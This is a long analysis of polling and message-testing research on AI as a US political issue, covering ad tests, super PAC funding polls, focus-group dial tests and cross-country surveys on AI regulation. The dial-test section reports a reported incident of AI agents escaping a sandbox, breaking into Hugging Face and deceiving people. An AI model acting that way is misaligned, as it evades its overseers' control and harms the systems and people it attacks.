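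Both organisations have an interest in the result. *How Dems will run on GOP's tax-and-spending bill* (Mueller, 2025) reports that Blue Rose has polled for the Democratic Party's House and Senate campaign committees. Blue Rose also tested ads for Future Forward, the main outside group supporting Kamala Harris in 2024, according to a press report that Eschaton quotes. The firm gains clients if Democrats think it can find winning messages. ITIF's funders would lose from the taxes and profit limits in the survey, and its article recommends ITIF's own plan for helping workers find new jobs.

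ITIF says that Blue Rose leads with the 69% who expect superintelligent AI to be harmful and buries the finding that 44% are optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. But both findings are on the same slide, under a heading that says Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI", and neither is in the summary at the front. ITIF's choice of the 44–41 split is also selective, because it leaves out a second question about optimism on that slide. When asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic.

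The criticism fits the climate coalition's document better, which ends with the claim that nearly seven in ten people believe "AI's rise will be mostly harmful for society". The survey asked a much narrower question, about what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans.

ITIF is right that the question about workers and companies is loaded. The first option would limit companies' profits, while the second would let them profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". People who think AI could create both jobs and profits have no option that fits their view. But ITIF's quotation omits the second option's argument in the industry's favour, that the incentives would help America outcompete the rest of the world. This is a version of the race objection, and only 20% chose the option that included it. The 58% is still a poor estimate of support for any particular law, because both options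 combine several ideas.

ITIF also says that Blue Rose primed people by telling them that the economy is rigged and that technology will "further stack the deck" against them. Those phrases come from Blue Rose's summary for readers, not from its published questions. The 64% who called America "rigged for the elite" were answering a December survey that also let them say things are mostly fair. The order of the questions might still have influenced people, but ITIF gives no evidence that it did.

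ITIF makes a better point about the cost of living. Blue Rose says that voters see rising costs and AI as "one unified threat", but the document includes no question about whether AI is making life more expensive. Its affordability questions and its AI questions mostly come from different surveys. The climate coalition's document provides some support for a connection. More people expected AI to affect the cost of living negatively than positively, by 17 points. The gap was 49 points for the number of US jobs, so prices seem to be a much smaller part of people's worry about AI.

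### Can a false ad have a real effect?

ITIF says that the claim about 75% of jobs has no credible basis and that estimates from mainstream economic research are nowhere near it. Blue Rose's script gives no source for its statement that AI "is projected" to eliminate those jobs. A campaign should not use a number like that without a source.

The measured effect can still be accurate, because an experiment can measure how people respond to a false statement. If the ad raised support for Democrats by 2 points among people who saw it, the effect would still be 2 points whether AI eliminated 75% of jobs or none. A criticism of the measurement would have to identify a problem with the sample, the random assignment or the questions.

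ITIF also goes too far in saying Blue Rose measured how well "this false claim" moves voters. People saw a whole ad, including promises of jobs, housing and health care. The 75% figure might account for most of the ad's effect or none of it, and it might even have made the ad less persuasive if viewers found it ridiculous. Showing some people the same ad without the figure would measure its effect.

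A version of the ad without the false number might work less well, and opponents could discredit the original by showing that the number is wrong. Blue Rose did not test the ad against such a rebuttal, so the score may overstate how well the ad would work in a contested election.

### Would voters punish candidates for taking AI money?

In 2026, AI industry money in super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, gave the industry's opponents a new accusation to make against candidates. In the October survey of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, about 85% were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending money to influence the midterms, according to Common Dreams. About 72% were concerned about money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group whose spending has become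 a liability in some Democratic primaries.

Roughly three-quarters of respondents, including about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received funding from super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong regulation, concluded that candidates seek the industry's support "at their own peril".

This poll measures agreement, so the result does not mean that such a candidate would lose three-quarters of their supporters, or any of them. "Less likely" describes a change, but Graham and Coppock found that people often answer questions about change by expressing an opinion they already hold. Someone who dislikes AI companies may say "less likely" to express that dislike. A Republican who says it may still prefer a Republican with AI money to a Democrat without it.

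To measure how many votes a candidate loses over AI money, a pollster could describe the same candidate to two randomly chosen groups and mention the money to only one. The description should include the candidate's party, because voters nearly always know it on election day. Data for Progress and Guardrails Action do not appear to have run such a test.

The information would at least be new to most people. Newsmax's *Voters Wary of AI, Crypto as Super PACs Surge* (2026) reports an April 2026 Politico poll of 2,035 adults, in which 9% had heard of Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network funded by AI investors and executives, and 48% had heard of the National Rifle Association. Voters can't hold a donation against a candidate if they have never heard of the donor, so an ad that tells them could in principle change votes, even though it relies on an existing dislike.

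The accusation is awkward for some supporters of AI safety. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards and opposes Leading the Future, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). (Public First Action is not the London polling firm called Public First.) The survey's question about AI companies' super PACs doesn't distinguish between money for regulation and money against it. If voters reject all money from AI companies, candidates who want strict rules and accept Anthropic's help could lose support too. A useful experiment would tell people both who the donor is and which policies the donor wants.

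Both networks have published their own polls of the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Public First Action's poll found Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI safety law, in the lead with 20%, while Leading the Future's found him well behind with 11%. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that each side said its poll showed it was making a difference. Neither poll can show that, because there was no comparison group of similar voters who had not seen the ads.

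TechNet's survey on state AI laws comes closest to a published message test from the industry's side, but it tested arguments for a national policy without a control group. Leading the Future may well test its ads in private, which would leave the public evidence on messages coming mostly from Democrats and supporters of regulation. They have more reason to publish successful attacks on AI companies than failed ones.

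### Does blame persuade, or match what people believe?

Voters distrusted AI companies well before the 2026 campaign. In July 2023, 82% said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In September 2025, 89% of Michigan voters supported action against what Tech Oversight Project's *Overwhelming Majority of Surveyed Voters Want Politicians to Do More* (2025) calls "Big Tech abuses". A year later, voters in 37 competitive congressional districts viewed AI companies unfavourably by two to one, according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*.

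With so much distrust, people will usually agree with a message that blames AI companies. In the University of Maryland's survey, most respondents found it convincing that corporations cut corners on safety testing, but the survey did not measure how many people that argument had persuaded. It is safest to assume that high agreement with messages about companies putting profit before safety mostly reflects what people already thought.

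People know much less about particular companies. In a December 2025 survey in the Blue Rose Research document for the climate coalition, 79% had not heard enough about Anthropic to have an opinion, and 35% said the same of OpenAI. Google, which also develops advanced AI, was popular, with 78% favourable and 19% unfavourable. Most voters already agree with an attack on "AI companies" but would disagree with one on Google. An attack on Anthropic has more room to change opinions because most people know little about the company. A campaign that tested only a message about AI companies in general could badly misjudge how people would respond to messages about particular ones.

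Polls about superintelligence have a similar problem. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. In it, 58% opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. These figures also measure only agreement, since the survey was not an experiment. Some of the 58% may object to the technology, and others to companies building it. Bryson Gillette could have separated these objections by replacing "companies" with "the government" for a random half of respondents.

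A message can win votes even if voters learn nothing new about AI companies from it. Many voters who distrust the companies may not know which candidate agrees with them. Rob Flaherty co-founded Tomorrow Together, a group that supported Democratic candidates who favour regulation. He said that voters "didn't know who to trust" on AI at the start of the campaign, according to the Associated Press's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). If he is right, an ad that blames AI companies could raise support for a candidate by showing voters that the candidate shares their distrust, without making anyone more worried about AI.

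The small scores for the data center messages suggest that blame alone has little effect. Tests on subjects other than AI suggest that adding a remedy helps. The Abundant Future's *Democrats Don't Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance* reports that the most effective messages in a Blue Rose test about the cost of living combined populism with concrete policies. Grow Progress, another ad-testing company, reports in *Contrast, Don't Just Criticize* that messages contrasting the two parties did better in its experiment than messages that only criticised Republicans. Both organisations had an interest in the answer.

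Tests that find much larger effects from populist messages usually have weaker designs. The New Republic's *Bashing Trump Isn't the Best Way to Win These Fickle Voters* reports that in a September 2026 test for the left-leaning group Way to Win, Democrats went from 1 point behind Republicans to 9 points ahead after people heard a series of messages. That 10-point swing is far larger than any of Blue Rose's scores for AI messages. But the researchers chose persuadable voters, gave them many messages and asked the same people before and after. Some respondents had probably worked out which party the survey favoured.

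No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see either a message blaming AI companies or one warning of catastrophe. The two messages could also work better together. If voters react less strongly to automation than to offshoring because there is nobody to blame, a warning about AI escaping control may have the same weakness. Naming the companies that chose to build the AI would give people someone to blame. Researchers could test this by showing people a warning, a message blaming the companies, both or neither, then asking about safety rules as well as candidates.

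The question about safety rules is essential because blaming AI companies can lead people to support remedies other than safety rules. Blue Rose's ad blames corporations and asks for guaranteed jobs, health care and a tax on AI profits. A voter could agree with the whole ad and still have no opinion on whether companies should have to test a dangerous model before releasing it.

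## Dial tests and focus groups

A dial test shows how an audience reacts to each sentence of a message, while a campaign ad test gives the whole message one score. In July 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran dial tests on a script about AI risk and found that conservatives doubted the part about catastrophe. Engagious replaced warnings from AI executives with an account of AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, and reports that the new account had "a sizable persuasive effect". This is a useful lead for campaigners, but the tests can't show how much of the improvement came from the break-in account, or whether other Americans would react the same way.

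### What the dial records

Participants listen to a script or watch a video. They turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software averages the readings moment by moment, usually with a separate line for each kind of participant. Here are invented averages on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Sentence | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| "AI chatbots are harming children." | 71 | 70 |
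| "The people who run AI companies say it could kill us all." | 68 | 46 |
| "Someone independent should test AI before companies release it." | 74 | 61 |

Conservatives average 59 over the three sentences, which looks like mild approval. Only the separate readings show that the second sentence lost them.

A dozen people can be enough to find such a sentence, because the pollster can compare each person's reading with their own reading a few seconds earlier. Suppose the table shows 12 conservatives, whose readings for a sentence have a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin of error on their average would be about 16 points. If their individual drops from the first sentence to the second have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the average drop would be about 13 points, so a drop of 24 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

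Those 12 people are not a random sample of conservatives, though, and without a control group the dial test can't show that the script changed anyone's views. The readings are also ambiguous, because someone may turn the dial down when a sentence sounds false or when it sounds true but horrible.

Pollsters therefore follow the dial test with a discussion. In its first round, Engagious found that "AI is making people dumber" was not very compelling because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. They did worry about its effect on children's education and development. For the second round, Engagious replaced the line with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, slightly more so among liberals. Narrative Strategies' *Bridging the Ideological Divide* describes how that consultancy similarly combined dial testing with other opinion research on an ad about American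 manufacturing to find what appealed to both supporters and opponents of Trump's movement.

A discussion can mislead too, since people may keep quiet after someone confident has called an argument silly. Dial readings partly check for this if participants give them privately and before anyone speaks.

### The two rounds

Engagious held the first round on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its hypothesis was that a script should start with people's present worries, use the credibility this earns to introduce catastrophe, and then turn to regulation. After both rounds, Engagious recommends this order:

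1. Present problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the Hugging Face break-in, as a case of an AI model escaping its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacking others and deceiving people.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Specific rules, as an answer to companies that don't take safety seriously.

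The third step contains both the misuse argument and the loss-of-control argument. Engagious doesn't report separate results for them, so the tests don't show which one participants found more convincing.

In the first round, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. More details of the break-in became public before the second round, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of it. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the future problems then no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering, and the revised script worked with men and women of both ideologies.

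Participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
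- Citizens would have more say over data centers.

This suggests that a campaign for these policies doesn't have to convince people that AI could kill everyone, because there are other reasons to want most of them. Someone who has never thought about an AI takeover may favour export controls because of China, or want a say over data centers because of electricity bills. But none of the six policies would directly ban a company from building a more powerful model, and support for such a limit may well depend on fear of catastrophe.

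The groups were also probably too small to show that worry made no difference. If 12 worried and 12 unworried people had answered, and about 85% of each group supported a policy, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 30 percentage points. Fear of catastrophe could also affect how high people rank AI among public issues, even if it doesn't affect which policies they support, but Engagious reports nothing about that.

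### Who paid, and how many took part?

Engagious doesn't name a client, give the number of participants or publish any dial scores. Its *Swing Voter Project* describes the firm as a "research and message refinement consultancy" and its president, Rich Thau, as an adviser to members of Congress, presidential campaigns and companies. The clients who praise it on its website include trade associations for insurers and franchise businesses. If a client paid for the AI tests, that client probably favoured regulation, though this is only an inference from Engagious' summary, which presents its main finding as a compelling case for "safety guardrails".

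Engagious's other focus groups give a rough idea of how many people took part. NPR's *We watched 2 focus groups of Georgia swing voters* (2026) reports 13 participants across two Engagious groups, and NPR's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump* (2026) reports 12 across two groups in North Carolina. If each round of the AI tests had four groups of that size, about 25 people took part in July and another 25 in August, though the actual groups may have been larger. Engagious has run its dial tests online since 2020, which makes it easier to include people from different parts of the country in one group.

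### Was it the break-in?

The account of the break-in probably helped. It described something that had already happened, whereas listeners who hear a warning from Altman or Amodei have to trust someone who sells the technology. Expert opinion also came last in the AI Impacts survey, although the text presenting it included low probabilities that could have reassured people.

Trippenbach and colleagues describe another likely reason, the availability heuristic, which is people's tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. They use it to explain the public reaction to Adam Raine's suicide, and they recommend stories of present harms over warnings of extinction. The break-in may have given the loss-of-control argument the kind of example they thought it lacked. The heuristic can also make an example more persuasive than it should be, because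 breaking into a company's computers is very different from killing everyone.

However, Engagious made at least three changes to the script between the rounds. It added the break-in, replaced the line about people getting dumber, and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". Participants then brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make a takeover seem like fantasy, but Engagious thinks the films gave its participants a familiar reference point. Perhaps people took the danger more seriously because the script admitted how strange it sounded, and would have done so without the break-in.

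The participants may also have differed. In groups this small, two or three conservatives who were easier to persuade could have changed the mood of a discussion. Engagious wrote the scripts and interpreted the reactions, and participants may have guessed what it hoped to hear.

News coverage of the break-in is a less likely explanation for the change, because most participants learned of the break-in from the script. Other AI news that summer could still have made them more receptive. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that by October, fears about losing control of AI had "burst into the national conversation". Many people who hear the script now will already know about the break-in, so the script may affect them differently.

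A randomised test could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would write four otherwise identical versions of the script, each citing either the executives or the break-in, with or without the admission about science fiction. A control group would hear a script on an unrelated subject. All participants would then say how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, how high AI ranks among public issues, and whether they support the six policies and a limit on building more powerful AI.

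With about 800 people per version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in support between the break-in and the executives. To detect whether the switch's effect is 5 points larger among conservatives than among liberals, researchers would need about 3,100 people per version, split evenly between the two groups.

Engagious doesn't report trying a version of the script that started with catastrophe, so nobody knows whether talking about jobs and children first made people more willing to listen to the rest. Researchers could test this by giving half of the participants the same passages with the catastrophe first.

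### The optimists' script and the objections to rules

Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, which did badly. Participants doubted its claims that AI would bring miraculous improvements in health, food production and the economy. They didn't accept that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use, or that it would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

This is weak evidence that the case for AI is unpersuasive. The pro-AI script relied on promises about the future, much as the July version of the safety script relied on predictions of disaster. The safety script was then changed to include a real event, and a fair comparison would include one in the pro-AI script too, such as a patient whom AI has already helped. Personal experience might be even more persuasive, since half an hour of office work with ChatGPT made British participants less likely to see AI as a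 serious threat. An industry campaign could also talk about prices or China instead of promising extraordinary benefits.

After hearing about the dangers, conservatives accepted government regulation, but grudgingly. They preferred specific rules to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A campaigner could answer both concerns by describing exactly what a rule would require and who would check it. In the University of Maryland's survey, the strongest objection to safety tests also came from distrust of bureaucracy.

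Some conservative men raised the race objection, fearing that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so the worry led them to favour a treaty rather than no rules. In Fox News' May poll, by contrast, six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently. The men at Engagious had just heard a long argument for regulation, and there may have been only a handful of them.

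### Worry about jobs without political action

People can want the government to act on AI while seeing nothing they could do about it themselves. The North Carolina groups met in May and consisted of people who had voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and Trump in 2024. One participant, Steve M., feared that AI would displace large numbers of workers and stop students from thinking for themselves. He would have liked AI to be "shut down", but thought this unlikely and wanted world leaders to regulate it together. Many of the others agreed. Thau, who moderated, told NPR that he heard "a sense of a lack of agency" and that the participants hoped political leaders would step in.

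Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, is similar. He mainly fears losing his job to self-driving trucks and also mentions *The Terminator*, but he says he can do nothing to control AI.

People in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. They also often talked about respect and about being replaceable. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that the worry is partly about dignity, since US unemployment was only 4.2% when they wrote. Seismic's respondents also saw technological change as something that happens to them. A campaign that promises only retraining or income support might miss part of what bothers these people, and could confirm their belief that adapting is up to them.

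Unlike Seismic's participants, the North Carolina voters wanted the government to solve the problem, possibly because Thau's groups discussed AI in general, including its effects on students and humanity, while the Seismic finding is about people's own jobs. But the two findings may also be compatible, because someone can hope that politicians will act and still doubt that their own vote or letter would make a difference.

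Swing voters are also an unusual audience. Lopez, who had watched the groups since January, says in *The complexities of covering swing voters* (Kurtzleben and Lopez, 2026) that most participants are not very political and that some may not vote in the midterms. Their sense of powerlessness might therefore be about politics as a whole. After ten months of such groups, each with about a dozen people, Lopez, Liasson and colleagues listed broad concern about AI and data centers among their five main takeaways in *NPR special* (2026). The series of groups is stronger evidence of this concern than a single group would be, but all the participants were Biden-to-Trump voters from a few competitive states.

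People don't always treat job loss as a private problem, since learning the risk to their own occupation made American workers more willing to join a union. A researcher could test whether people fail to act because they don't connect job loss with politics. Everyone would read the same warning about jobs, and a random half would also read a few sentences about a pending bill and how to contact their representative. The researcher would then count how many people in each half did so. Everyone would need the same contact form at the end, since otherwise the extra sentences might work only by making it easier to write to a representative.

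## Differences between countries and between groups

Engagious found that conservatives and liberals reacted differently to the same sentences, so a campaign has to decide whom to address. Most published comparisons between groups and countries show who is already worried about AI. They provide much less evidence about whose minds a message would change, and the most worried group isn't necessarily the easiest to persuade.

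### Levels and effects

A level is the share of a group that already holds an opinion before hearing a message. A group with a high level may show only a small effect, as in these invented results for a warning about AI:

| Share worried about AI | Control group | Read the warning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| City residents | 75% | 78% | +3 |
| Rural residents | 50% | 57% | +7 |

City residents are much more worried, but the warning has a larger effect on rural residents. The effect could easily have been larger on city residents instead. At Harvard, people who had heard little about the danger changed their estimates more than those who had heard a great deal, while the essays in the Stanford experiments most affected people who already agreed with them.

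Even these results wouldn't establish that rural residents are easier to persuade. Suppose each percentage comes from 500 people. The margin of error is about 6 points on the rural effect and 5 points on the city effect, so only the rural effect is statistically significant. The warning may still work equally well in both places, because the two effects differ by 4 points and the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the effects, the researchers would need nearly 17,000 people in total.

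Few experiments on AI are that large. The experiment by Battiston and colleagues came closest, and its speeches about AI and jobs had similar effects in the United States, Germany and Italy.

### The five-country survey

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report most of the results for the five countries combined, and these combined figures don't show how the countries differ. Across all five, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships, slightly more than the share concerned about jobs, and 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more concerned than average. Among parents, 52% worried about their child becoming friends with an AI, and 69% worried about their child having a romantic relationship with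 one.

Trippenbach and colleagues describe Europeans as more optimistic than Americans, but they base this on other surveys. In one, over 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robotics at work positively. In another, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. These questions are so different that the same person could easily give both answers.

The researchers also used the five-country survey to look for audiences. Respondents placed themselves between two opposing statements on each of 15 questions. The researchers combined related answers into a few indices, and an algorithm grouped people with similar scores into 20 segments. They selected five segments whose members were more likely to take civic action and either worried more about AI or felt their jobs were more exposed to it.

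They highlight two of the five segments. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and worry about their own jobs, while "World Guardians" are older, wealthier and more concerned about society. They estimate that these two segments include about 51 million people across the five countries, and describe them as "the easiest to mobilize".

The survey doesn't support that claim, because no respondent saw a message. The researchers selected these people because they were already worried and politically active. They may be good recruits for a campaign that needs volunteers soon, but a message might change their behaviour very little if they would have signed the petition anyway. A controlled experiment within each segment could show whether the message adds any signatures.

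### What people in seven countries want from AI rules

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

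The table shows average support for regulation on a seven-point scale, then how many percentage points more often people chose a proposal when it included the named feature.

| Country | Support for regulation | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | +1.3 | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
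| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| India | 4.77 | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4 |

Support for regulation was almost the same in China and the United Kingdom, but the safety aim mattered far more to British respondents than to Chinese ones. Its effect differed by about 21 points between the two countries, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

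Inattention doesn't explain it either. Random answers make every effect look smaller, but 69% of Chinese respondents passed a demanding attention check, compared with 62% of British ones. China's high score for regulation is harder to interpret because Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did. The researchers attribute this to differences in how people use rating scales, which may also have raised the score for regulation.

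The researchers suggest that people in China and India put less weight on safety because they want economic growth from technology. Another possibility is that many Chinese respondents trust their government to ensure safety whatever a proposal says. Axios cites a 2023 KPMG study in which 86% of people in China were confident that the government could regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in the United Kingdom. Chinese respondents also saw AI more as an opportunity than respondents in the other countries did, and those who saw it that way generally had a weaker preference for safety.

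Smaller differences between countries are less certain. British respondents preferred international rules and Americans had no clear preference, but the gap between them is 3.0 points with a margin of error of about 3.1. The result for India is less precise than a sample of 2,060 people would normally give. Few people with little education had joined the online panel, so the researchers gave some of them up to 17 times the average weight. By a standard approximation, the weighted Indian sample is only about as precise as an unweighted sample of 300 people.

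The researchers also tested whether the safety effect differed between social groups by comparing 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The effect was 8.5 points smaller in the elite group, with a margin of error of about 2 points. People with more education and higher incomes generally supported regulation more, so this is another case in which higher support went with a smaller effect.

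Part of that difference between elite and other respondents may reflect differences between countries. Nearly half of the Indian respondents and 35% of the Chinese ones counted as high-income, compared with about 13% of Americans, Germans and Britons. The elite group therefore probably contained many people from the two countries where safety mattered least. Comparing elite and other respondents within each country would help check this.

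These effects show which rules people already prefer, not how a warning about AI would affect their views. The three subjects (work, policing and war) also didn't include AI escaping human control. Researchers would need to run controlled experiments in Brazil, India or South Africa to learn whether a loss-of-control or misuse message works there. Trippenbach and colleagues say that most surveys like theirs cover only the United States, and that people may respond differently where the media, politics and experience of technology differ.

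Translation would make such an experiment harder. The seven-country study used professional translations of plain questions, but a persuasive message depends more on tone than a plain question does. A phrase such as "lose control of AI" could sound technical in one language and frightening in another. If a message worked in Brazil and failed in Germany, the cause might be a difference between the audiences or between the translations. Testing several versions in each language would help to separate the two.

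### Americans, Dutch and British people on extinction

In an earlier study, the Existential Risk Observatory asked American and Dutch respondents to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, without giving them a list. According to Rethink Priorities, about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI.

Rethink Priorities put a similar question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov gave British people a list in 2023, 17% chose AI. Some people may find extinction from AI plausible only once someone suggests it, or may worry that naming it would look silly.

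These percentages measure levels rather than changes, so they can't show whether a warning would affect the Dutch more than Americans. They do suggest that most people in all three countries didn't think of AI when asked about extinction, so a message could have brought it to mind for many of them.

Among British voters, supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI. Rethink Priorities is cautious about this result, partly because people could list only three causes. Reform voters were less likely to name climate change, which left more of them with room to name AI, so they may have named it more often without being more afraid of it.

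### Which messages different Americans chose

The same problem affects the October 2025 choice test. Trippenbach and colleagues describe how the six themes ranked in different groups:

- People aged 65 and over who had adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children.
- Women favoured the messages about children more than men did, and people without children ranked that theme second.
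- People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 were more attentive to mental health.
- Weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.
- Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Scores in a choice test average zero within every group, so if a group scores one theme lower, it must score others higher. Suppose young and old people find the extinction messages equally compelling, but young people care less about the messages on children. Young people will then pick the children messages less often, and existential risk can rise in their ranking even though they find it no more persuasive than old people do. Even in fourth place, existential risk is still in the bottom half of the ranking.

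The youngest group was small too, probably about 125 people, since those aged 18 to 24 make up roughly 12% of American adults. In a group that size, chance could change a typical message's score by 0.06 to 0.12, about three times as much as in the full sample. That might be enough to move existential risk up or down a place or two in the ranking. A campaign that wants to use extinction messages with young people therefore has reason to run a larger test, but little evidence that such messages will work.

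Trippenbach and colleagues say the result for weapons reflects a "security-oriented worldview" among Trump voters and older people. If that is right, conservatives might be more receptive to misuse arguments. But the result may only mean that Trump voters disliked the inequality messages more than other people did, which would have raised their scores for other themes.

### Party, age and sex in the polls

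Polls now find Democrats more worried than Republicans about the speed of AI development, but this gap is fairly new. Axios reported in 2023 that three in four people in both parties thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that both parties equally supported a careful approach in June 2024. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) says that Republicans were the more concerned party from 2021 until the two drew level in June 2025. The September 2026 figures come from the AP-NORC poll reported in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

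| Poll | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Prefer a careful approach to racing ahead | 75% | 75% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

The last two polls asked nearly the same question and found almost the same overall share of Americans saying "too fast", but the gap between the parties was 5 points in one and 22 in the other. Between the two polls, President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. If so, the share saying "too fast" fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats, leaving the national figure almost unchanged. The two pollsters also used different panels and treated independents differently. YouGov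 reported independents separately, while AP-NORC's other 2026 polls counted those who lean towards a party as members of it. One pollster would have to repeat its own question to show how much the gap had grown.

The parties agree more about what the government should do. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought it important to protect workers and keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. A loss-of-control message would therefore appeal to a priority that most people in both parties share, while Republicans might be more receptive to the AI race objection.

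Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to expect AI to do harm in particular areas. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 50% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to harm film, music and the other arts over the next ten years. The figures for harm to the effectiveness of government were 37% and 22%.

Some of these answers may reflect opinions of the president as much as opinions of AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February, Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. In a CBS News poll, most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. A warning could therefore frighten Democrats without making them trust this administration to act. But in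 the seven-country study, trust in government was not clearly related to support for regulation, so distrust may be a smaller obstacle than it seems.

Women are more cautious than men in several polls. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* reports that in December 2025, women, especially mothers, were more likely to favour a slower pace. In a later Fox poll, described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, women were more likely to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. The later poll is probably from January, since its figures closely match the January figures in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

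In Fox's December poll, voters under 30 were more cautious than those aged 65 and over, but in its later poll the older voters were more cautious. The December question contrasted caution with staying ahead of countries like China, which may matter more to older people. This can't fully explain the difference, because the AP-NORC and YouGov polls also differ on age and neither question mentioned China. AP-NORC found that 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's poll, 28% of adults under 45 said the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older people.

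### Why group results are fragile

AP-NORC (2026) published margins of error by party for a May poll of 1,117 adults, about the size of the choice test. The margin was 3.8 points for the whole sample, 5.9 for Republicans, 5.8 for Democrats and 8.7 for independents. The margin on the gap between Democrats and Republicans would be about 8 points, so a 5-point gap like YouGov's could be due to chance. Larger samples shrink these margins, but slowly. An April poll of 2,596 adults, also in AP-NORC (2026), had margins of 4.3 points for Republicans and 3.8 for Democrats, or nearly 6 on the gap.

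A message experiment splits the sample further, because each party needs its own control group. If the pollsters had shown a message to half of the people in the May poll, the margin of error would have been about 12 points for its effect in each party and about 17 points for the difference between the two effects. If the message had raised concern by 10 points among Democrats and not at all among Republicans, the experiment would probably have missed the difference.

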